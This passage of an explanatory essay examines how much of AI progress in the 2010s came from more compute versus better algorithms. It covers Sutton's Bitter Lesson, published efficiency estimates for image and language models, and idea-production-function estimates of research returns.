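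Developers could use scaling laws to predict how far a larger training run would reduce the loss, but not which new abilities would come with it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had used the phrase "more is different" to suggest that larger models might gain abilities that the loss didn't predict.

### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In March 2019, before the language results, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made a broader argument for compute. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. His argument has four premises:

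1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, it stops helping and even holds back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, using more compute for search and learning.

Sutton concludes from the history of AI that researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving as compute grows. One such method is search, which means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. In 1997, a program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and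 in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

These cases support the fourth premise better than the third. The chess program Deep Blue also relied on a good deal of human knowledge, and its makers employed a grandmaster to help improve how it judged positions. A few famous successes don't show how often general methods failed for reasons other than a lack of compute.

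Sutton attributes the pattern to compute getting steadily cheaper. That may be true over 70 years, but in the 2010s developers got more compute mainly by spending more.

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still contributing, but in different ways. They had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, because learning this from examples would take vastly more compute. They still chose the design of almost every network, and they labelled the training images. Brooks considered this labelling as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

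Another of Brooks's examples was a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network could not reliably identify colours under changing light. Brooks also objected to how much data and money networks required. They may need millions of examples to learn a concept that children can learn from a handful, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Moore's law was slowing down, and chips built for one kind of network would have to be redesigned when the networks changed.

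The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in October 2020, soon provided a test of part of this dispute. It had much less built-in knowledge of how images work than earlier networks. It did somewhat worse than those networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better when trained on Google's 300 million images. Built-in knowledge was therefore valuable when data was scarce and became less valuable as data and compute grew, much as Sutton's second and third premises predict.

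Brooks was right that large training runs would become too expensive for universities, but wrong to expect that this would soon stop progress. His main point about human work also holds for the Vision Transformer, since people designed it and collected its images. Sutton does not really deny this. In his account of speech recognition, progress came when massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", which took work by researchers.

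### Are the returns to compute diminishing?

Returns to compute clearly diminish when measured by loss, because the power law means that each further improvement takes more compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyzed the returns for AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. By the same trend, $1 billion would bring it to about 80 percent and $1 trillion to only 90. But people had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models.

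*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a more recent, sceptical estimate that ten times the compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is only weak evidence that progress is ending, because no score can exceed 100 percent and the paper's own curve levels off near 95, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. Even a gain from 90 to 92 percent removes a fifth of the remaining mistakes.

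If returns to compute keep falling, developers with small budgets should eventually catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will end up with little advantage. Their model assumes that the task is always to predict the next token in a fixed kind of text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that the conclusion depends on the measure, because only a score with a maximum has to level off. Even so, it reports sharply diminishing returns to compute spent on answering a question, including on METR's measure, which has no maximum and tracks how long a task AI systems can complete.

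Compute is still a good guide to what the best models can do. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute. Curves fitted to earlier models predicted the best attainable scores for later ones well on four of six tests. But in mathematics, the best attainable score kept rising for the same amount of compute.

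*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance among the leading models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Among smaller models, methods mattered far more, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

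## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

People also improved AI systems by finding methods that needed less compute. In image recognition, where the measurements are best, a 2019 network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less compute. If training compute doubled every six months over those seven years, better methods accounted for a little over a quarter of the growth in effective compute. For language models, the estimated gains are larger but much less certain, and part of them came from the growth in compute itself.

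### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress at a fixed level of performance because a higher test score can come from better methods or just more chips.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for ImageNet. They retrained AlexNet, which included the right label among its five guesses for 79.1 percent of images. They then found how much training newer networks needed to do as well, mostly by running published code themselves. The saving has two parts, because a network can need fewer passes through the images or fewer operations in each pass:

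| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

EfficientNet, a Google network, needed four passes through the training data, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. On this measure, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over the period.

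Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including batch normalisation, removing connections that contribute little, and adding shortcuts that carry information past a layer. Batch normalisation keeps the numbers passing between a network's layers within a steady range, and its inventors had reported a 14-fold saving on one network. Some of the saving came from choosing a suitable network size. Shrinking a ResNet to fit this fairly easy target made it 2.1 times as efficient. EfficientNet, whose design came partly from an automated search, was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

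The figure of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the adjustments to the newer networks shrank during training. This often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold, with little effect on the networks' final accuracy. The figure also covers only the final training run, not the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design.

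Other omissions make the figure too low. The count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. It also leaves out improvements that only help at a higher level of performance. VGG-11, a 2014 network, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach any accuracy that both could reach, so it doesn't count as progress on this measure.

Efficiency rose faster in translation. In 2017, the transformer beat a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it at Go with an eighth of the compute. Within a few months, OpenAI cut the compute needed for its Dota 2 video game program to a fifth. The Go and Dota 2 results each came from a single laboratory refining its own recent work, so they are poor evidence of how fast the whole field was improving.

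### Estimates from published results

The choice of performance target can change the answer a great deal. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer ones seem to save little. But old methods might not reach a hard target with any amount of compute, which makes newer ones seem to account for all the progress. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to label 60 percent of ImageNet images correctly with one guess halved every 7.7 months in their data. For 88 percent, it halved in less than a month.

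Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of many networks to avoid choosing a single target. The formula is like a scaling law, except that a given amount of compute or data can achieve more each year. The estimated yearly improvement is the measure of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of older English text.

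The table shows the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved, and what that rate implies over seven years:

| Study | Task | Halving time | 95% range | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | matching AlexNet | 16 months | not given | 44× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | recognising images | 9 months | 4 to 25 months | 650× (10× to 2 million×) |
| Ho and colleagues | predicting text | 8 months | 5 to 14 months | 1,400× (64× to 110,000×) |

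The two statistical studies show that methods improved but do not establish precisely by how much, because small differences in the rate compound into enormous differences in the total. When Ho and colleagues combined their ten best-fitting formulas instead of relying on one, the range for language widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

The range also leaves out a possible bias. The formula assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in a given year, but the laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods. If so, it is hard to tell whether compute or methods produced a better score. In a review of these estimates, Epoch AI reports a calculation by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this bias could make the estimated growth in efficiency up to nine times slower.

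Better training text also counts as better methods in these estimates, because Ho and colleagues could not separate the two. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the measured progress in language models. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute. It did so by learning from BERT's outputs, which required training BERT first. The 44-fold ImageNet estimate does not have this problem, because every network learned from the same images.

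### Splitting the growth in effective compute

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give effective compute, so it is natural to compare their contributions by counting doublings. If compute grows eightfold and efficiency fourfold, effective compute grows 32-fold, which is three doublings from compute and two from better algorithms.

From 2012 to 2019, algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet rose 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings. If training compute doubled every six months, it doubled 14 times in those seven years and grew about 16,000-fold. Together, these gains would have increased effective compute 720,000-fold, or 19.5 doublings, with better algorithms accounting for 28 percent of the doublings.

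The result depends on the two growth rates:

methods' share = compute doubling time ÷ (compute doubling time + efficiency doubling time)

With 6 and 16 months, this is 6 ÷ 22, or 27 percent. (The 28 percent above differs because 16 months is a rounded figure.) The columns below use three published rates for compute: OpenAI's trend for a few very large projects up to 2017, the rough rate for important models in general, and Sevilla and colleagues' rate for the largest models from late 2015.

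| Efficiency doubles every | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | Every 6 months | Every 9.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 18% | 27% | 38% |
| 9 months (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 27% | 40% | 52% |
| 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 30% | 43% | 55% |

The uncertainty within each study matters as much as the choice between them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every 4 to 25 months. If the compute used doubled every six months, better methods account for 19 to 60 percent of the progress.

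Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for 2012 to 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5 million-fold rise in effective compute. Better methods supplied 20 percent of the doublings in that rise. But the 300,000-fold figure depends on the disputed estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's newer estimate implies only 1,400-fold growth in compute, which raises the share from better methods to 31 percent.

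All these splits apply the efficiency of one kind of model to systems of very different sizes and purposes. Hernandez and Brown call their split speculative for this reason, although they think 25-fold is more likely to be too low than too high.

The two statistical studies also split the credit in another way, by dividing up the improvement in test scores. Suppose an old system scores 60, better methods alone would raise it to 66, more compute alone would raise it to 68, and both together raise it to 80. If the methods come first, they add 6 points and compute adds 14. If compute comes first, it adds 8 and the methods add 12. Averaging the two orders gives the methods 9 points and compute 11. This average is called a Shapley value, after the economist who devised it. The table gives the results for some well-known systems:

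| From | To | Better methods | More compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet (2012) | Vision Transformer (2020) | 44% | 56% |
| an early language network (2012) | an LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| the same early network (2012) | GPT-3 (2020) | 19% | 81% |
| a transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | 7% | 93% |

In both fields, better methods mattered most in the first half of the decade. Their share then fell, probably because compute for language models was growing so fast by 2019 that it outweighed everything else. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in efficiency gains after the transformer appeared, which suggests that researchers were not running out of ideas.

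### Ideas that needed little compute

Many of the decade's most useful ideas came from small experiments. OpenAI listed six examples alongside its 2018 analysis of the largest training runs. For comparison, training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days of compute, and training GPT-3 took about 3,600.

| Idea | Date | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers so that related words have similar lists | October 2013 | under 0.00045 |
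| Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and generate new examples | December 2013 | under 0.0000055 |
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes | June 2014 | under 0.006 |
| Attention, which lets a translation network look back at the relevant words of the original | September 2014 | 0.018 |
| Adam, a rule for how far to adjust each parameter | December 2014 | under 0.0007 |
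| The transformer, a network built mainly out of attention | June 2017 | 0.089 |

GPT-3 is a transformer, so it uses attention, and OpenAI trained it with Adam. All three ideas came from researchers who had tested them with tiny amounts of compute. Even the transformer experiment, the largest in the table, used 40,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Training DeepMind's Atari program took about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days, 200 times less than AlexNet.

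The list is good evidence that a group could make an important discovery without a huge training run. It is weaker evidence that finding such ideas took little compute overall, because each figure excludes the failed attempts that came before the successful result. OpenAI also picked these examples because they were important and small, so they do not show how often important ideas needed little compute.

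An older experiment gives more direct evidence of what ideas can do on their own. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, then added modern training techniques, including Adam's successor and the method AlexNet used to avoid memorising its images. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer did badly when Karpathy limited it to the original network's compute, so one of the best designs of 2020 would have been of little use in 1989.

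### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on scale explains most of the measured progress in language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

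They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put back older components one at a time. The effects were modest:

- A newer way of telling the network where each word stands in the text made training 1.44 times as efficient.
- Moving the step that keeps the numbers between layers steady made it 1.87 times as efficient.
- Adam's successor was also up to 1.87 times as efficient as the older rule for adjusting parameters.
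- Newer schedules for reducing the size of the adjustments during training saved less than 5 percent.

If their separate gains multiplied, the changes since the original transformer should have made training 3.4 times as efficient, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all the old components. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components of the same age work well together. They compare mixing old and new components to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T.

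Adam also makes it practical to train transformers on large batches. With the older rule, Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to train one on batches of more than 128 examples. Developers need large batches to split training across many chips, so a method that makes them work can be far more useful than its compute savings in a small test suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design, across a range of sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A revision of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9, but the transformer's advantage still grows with scale.

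The transformer's advantage grows because its error falls faster as compute increases. In the fitted formulas, the exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a developer gives the transformer ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, times its previous compute to match the transformer's error. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

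Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Suppose researchers had stopped inventing methods after the transformer, while developers increased compute a thousandfold. The efficiency of their models would still have risen about 14-fold when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an earlier transformer. A study that assumes efficiency improves with time would attribute the 14-fold gain to a steady flow of new methods, when it came from applying more compute to a single method.

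By this account, 91 percent of the efficiency gains up to 2025, counted in doublings, came from the only two changes whose value depends on scale. These were the transformer, which was the only one of the two to arrive before 2020, and the correction in 2022 that led developers to train on more text.

This argument applies much more to the estimates for language than to Hernandez and Brown's result for images. The newer image networks matched AlexNet with less compute than AlexNet used, so their advantage did not depend on larger training runs. Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain in that way. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not see even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models, and they warn that their work is not evidence that a very small model could match a large one.

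### How far the small experiments can be stretched

The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. To estimate the gains at the scale of recent models, the researchers had to extrapolate their results to about 10^23 FLOP.

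Small changes to the lines make a large difference when they are extended that far. The paper first put the total gain in efficiency by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the revision reduces it to 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the revised total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, assuming the new lines still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Without that condition, the range is 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold.

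The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Turning off one standard technique, which makes sense only for small datasets, cut the loss of an LSTM in the study from 6.5 to 5.9. Further tuning might narrow the gap, or even change how it grows. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hid part of the transformer's advantage on longer text.

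Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models, by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. The gap therefore probably does grow with scale, but its size in a model like GPT-3 is largely guesswork. Ho and colleagues, using published results instead of new experiments, estimated that switching to the transformer improved models as much as using 7.2 times as much compute, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7.

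### Could compute have done it by itself?

The estimates show that progress depended on new methods as well as more compute. In 2019, a developer still using AlexNet's methods would have needed 44 times as much compute as one using EfficientNet's to reach AlexNet's level of accuracy. With compute doubling every six months, making up that difference would have taken almost three more years. For harder targets, the delay would have been longer, and some might have stayed out of reach.

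Progress would have suffered much more without the growth in compute. At one doubling every 16 months, better methods would have taken almost 19 years to replace 14 doublings of compute. More compute was probably the largest single source of progress over the decade, and it clearly was for language models from 2018 to 2020. Before about 2015, better methods may have contributed more, at least in image recognition.

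Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that compute mattered more than the usual estimates suggest, but not that the transformer mattered less. An LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would have been worse than GPT-3, perhaps so much worse that a transformer could have matched it with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute. But a researcher with the transformer and two graphics cards in 2012 would have gained much less from it than OpenAI did in 2020. Because compute and better algorithms make each other more valuable, the progress can't be divided into a percentage for each.

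## Were the better algorithms themselves a product of more researchers and more compute?

People found the better algorithms of the 2010s, but the field's growth may not have sped up their discovery. If a field that had stayed at its 2010 size would still have produced the transformer in 2017, then growth in researchers and compute does not explain the part of progress that came from better methods. Economists have a standard equation for how discovery responds to research effort, and several groups have applied it to AI. Their estimates are consistent with a large effect, but there is too little data to demonstrate one.

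### The idea production function

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that keeping up with Moore's law eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while overall productivity growth has slowed, so a given amount of research now adds about 1/41 as much growth as it did then.

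An idea production function is an equation that relates research inputs to the rate of new discoveries. Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, had proposed a widely used version in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^−β

- A is the level of the technology. For AI, it is usually algorithmic efficiency.
- I is research effort at a given time, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.
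- λ measures how much faster discovery goes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 3/4, at which doubling the researchers speeds up discovery by only 68 percent. One reason is that people duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve a technology half as fast, in percentage terms, once it is four times as good.

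The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 0.32, so productivity doubles once for about every three doublings of research effort.

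### A worked example from image recognition

On ImageNet, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. The number of researchers probably grew by 10 to 30 percent a year. If research effort grew 30 percent a year, it doubled every 32 months, so r, the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort, was about 2. The table also includes 45 percent, the growth rate of AI papers on arXiv, as an upper extreme, and compares the 16-month figure with the statistical estimate of 9 months.

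| Yearly growth in research effort | Effort doubles every | r if efficiency doubles every 16 months | r if efficiency doubles every 9 months | Seven-year gain with no growth in effort (16-month case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 months | 5.5 | 9.7 | 16× |
| 20% | 46 months | 2.9 | 5.1 | 10× |
| 30% | 32 months | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8× |
| 45% | 22 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6× |

The last column gives the efficiency gain if the field had stopped growing in 2012, assuming that λ is 1. In the row for 30 percent, β is 0.5, so a constant research effort raises the square root of efficiency by the same amount each year. Efficiency initially grows at a rate of 0.52 a year, so its square root rises by 0.26 a year. After seven years, the square root has risen from 1 to 2.8 and efficiency has risen eightfold. A doubling every 16 months gives a 38-fold rise over the same period.

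With a high r, more of the progress of the 2010s would have happened without the extra people. If effort grew only 10 percent a year, ideas must have been so easy to find that a field of constant size would still have achieved a 16-fold gain. Forecasters often treat a high r as good news for AI progress, because it also means that extra effort produces larger gains.

### Estimates from counts of authors

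*Estimating Idea Production* compares published rates of efficiency growth for four kinds of software with the number of people who wrote papers on each. The doubling times for authors below follow from the survey's simple growth ratios.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
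| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The result for computer vision depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. The number of authors doubles every 13 months because it includes only people whose papers the OpenAlex database labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Few people were writing such papers in 2012, so the number rose quickly. The number of papers at the top computer vision conferences grew by only about 12 percent a year. If research effort grew at that rate, r would be about 8 instead of 1.4.

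The ranges do not include this uncertainty. They also rest on a single average rate of efficiency growth for each field and on broad starting assumptions about λ and β. The rate for SAT solvers is itself rough, because it comes from a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and from the usual two-year doubling for hardware.

Other researchers have nonetheless built on such estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 for software, but allows about a tenfold range in a related parameter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares several measures of software progress with growth in the number of researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

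Estimates of r for the mid-2020s are close to 1, partly because they count staff at a few fast-growing companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and cites staff growth of 2.3- to 2.4-fold, which puts r slightly above 1. OpenAI and its rivals also learn from researchers elsewhere, whose numbers grow more slowly, so including them would raise r.

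The best data come from a chess program called Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes on a shared system. *Estimating Idea Production* measures their effort by the number of tests per day and compares it with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of 2.4. But a fuller statistical analysis that tracked the fluctuations in both series gave only 0.8. The simple division in the worked example could also be wrong by a factor of about three.

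### Experiments as a second input

Machine learning researchers also need compute to test their ideas. With more of it, the same staff can test more ideas, or test them on larger networks where their benefits may be easier to see.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines staff and compute into one measure of research effort, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. The reasoning is that a sensible laboratory moves money towards whichever input brings more progress per dollar, until neither has an advantage. The share it spends on each input then indicates how much a 1 percent increase in that input adds to its research effort.

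The next table applies this method to ImageNet under three assumptions: staff grew 20 percent a year, experiment compute grew 3.2-fold a year (as training compute did for notable models), and efficiency doubled every 16 months.

| Compute's share of research spending | Research effort doubles every | r | Seven-year gain with no growth in staff or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46 months | 2.9 | 10× |
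| 25% | 19 months | 1.2 | 5× |
| 50% | 12 months | 0.8 | 4× |
| 67% | 10 months | 0.6 | 3× |

Including compute makes growth in inputs look much more important. If compute made up half of research spending, a field that stopped growing in 2012 would have become only four times as efficient by 2019, instead of 38 times. Under these assumptions, more than three of the five doublings in efficiency depended on growth in staff and compute. But if experiment compute grew more slowly than training compute, the true values would be closer to those in the first row.

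Compute's share of AI research spending in the 2010s is uncertain. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson fitted an idea production function to 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021, using each model's compute and an estimate of its authors' skill based on their publications. They conclude that deep learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research generally. At US universities, equipment and software made up about 6 percent of research spending in science and engineering. If the fivefold ratio applies to that share, compute would account for about 30 percent of spending on deep learning research.

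That estimate may overstate compute's role in discovery. The data record the compute used for each published model, and some of the better results may simply have come from training larger networks. Still, the finding helps explain how research effort could grow faster than the number of researchers, since a company can buy more chips within months, while training a new researcher takes years.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give compute a smaller role. They observed that over the long run, AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled every two. In their equation, output depends on computing power raised to the power 0.20 and the number of researchers raised to the power 0.80. They based these weights on the share of income that US research organisations pay to their employees. With a weight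 of 0.20, computing power must double five times to double output, which takes ten years and so matches the growth in papers and patents.

The fit is less impressive for the 2010s. Douglas and Verstyuk measure all computing equipment in the United States and assume that AI research used a constant share of it. But Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share almost certainly grew. Their index of results on thousands of machine learning tests also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers did.

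Faster growth in AI compute could explain this difference. If compute for AI doubled every six months, a weight of 0.20 would be enough to double output every two and a half years with no additional researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk say that using the faster growth rate would improve the fit for most of their measures but worsen it for papers.

Little direct evidence shows how much compute laboratories used for experiments, even in recent years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. A press report on the same company and year put research compute at only a third of training compute. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, and either could be a poor guide to how a laboratory used its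 compute in 2015.

### Could compute replace researchers?

A weighted average of staff and compute works only if a laboratory can make up for having less of one by using more of the other. Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for 100 test runs a month doubles its number of chips. If compute can replace researchers, the laboratory can test ideas less selectively and still make faster progress. If the two are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, the new chips may sit idle because the researchers don't have enough ideas worth testing.

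In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how laboratories responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Companies that can easily replace researchers with compute should have bought a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. Compute and researchers are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

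Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This means that when pay rises 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses about 28 percent more compute per employee.

They then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. A test that was informative for a 2015 network might reveal little about GPT-4. The leading models had grown so quickly that experiments close to their size had become more expensive relative to staff. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

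The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of experiments at the size of the leading models never changes, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people outside research, and they estimated some of the pay from job advertisements and similar sources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

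If compute could replace researchers in the 2010s, its rapid growth might have produced many of the better algorithms even with a much smaller field. If it couldn't, the slower growth in staff would have limited progress, and more chips would have helped only as long as there were enough people to use them. Either result fits the human-inputs reading, because people supplied both inputs.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie algorithms most closely to compute. They try to explain the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with 50% success. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiment compute alone. If r is 1 and a developer triples both its training compute and its experiment compute each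 year, efficiency also triples, so effective compute grows ninefold. If both kinds of compute grow only 1.73-fold a year, so does efficiency, and effective compute grows threefold. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rates of effective compute and the horizon.

This result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is what limits research, so it is not evidence that compute produced the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues did test another part of the model, and found that in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, more training compute led to longer horizons at a fairly steady rate. But each family used the same methods throughout, so the test doesn't show how researchers discovered those methods. The data on horizons also begin only in 2019. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon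 growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### Separating inputs that grew together

The estimates of r do not show that effort caused progress. They come from dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, and the same calculation would give a number for any two quantities that grew steadily over the same years, even if they were unrelated.

In the worked example, where effort grows 30 percent a year and r is 2, a field that stayed the same size would have achieved an eightfold gain if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the gain would have been 13-fold. As λ approaches zero, effort matters less and the gain approaches the full 38-fold. Both series would show the same steady growth in every case.

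Even long records may not solve the problem. *Estimating Idea Production* reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The paper could not rule out that effort had no effect. The record for AI in the 2010s is much shorter, and staff, compute, data and funding all grew quickly over that period.

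A better test needs data in which effort rises and falls separately from efficiency. Data from the chess program Stockfish come closest to this, because the number of tests per day varied a good deal. Stockfish improved faster when more tests were run, and a link that strong would have appeared by chance less than 1 percent of the time if testing had no effect. This is the best statistical evidence that effort matters in software research, but it comes from only one program.

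Comparing fields gives weaker support. Computer vision and reinforcement learning gained researchers much faster than SAT solvers and linear programming did, and their efficiency also grew faster. But researchers may have moved into computer vision because it was already improving quickly, just as investors did. To rule this out, a study would need a factor that changed research effort without affecting progress in any other way. *Estimating Idea Production* looked for such a factor in the chess data and did not find a convincing one.

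The gaming market had made graphics chips fast and cheap before AI researchers used them to run experiments. This makes it more plausible that compute led to better algorithms, at least early in the decade. But one episode is not enough data to estimate r.

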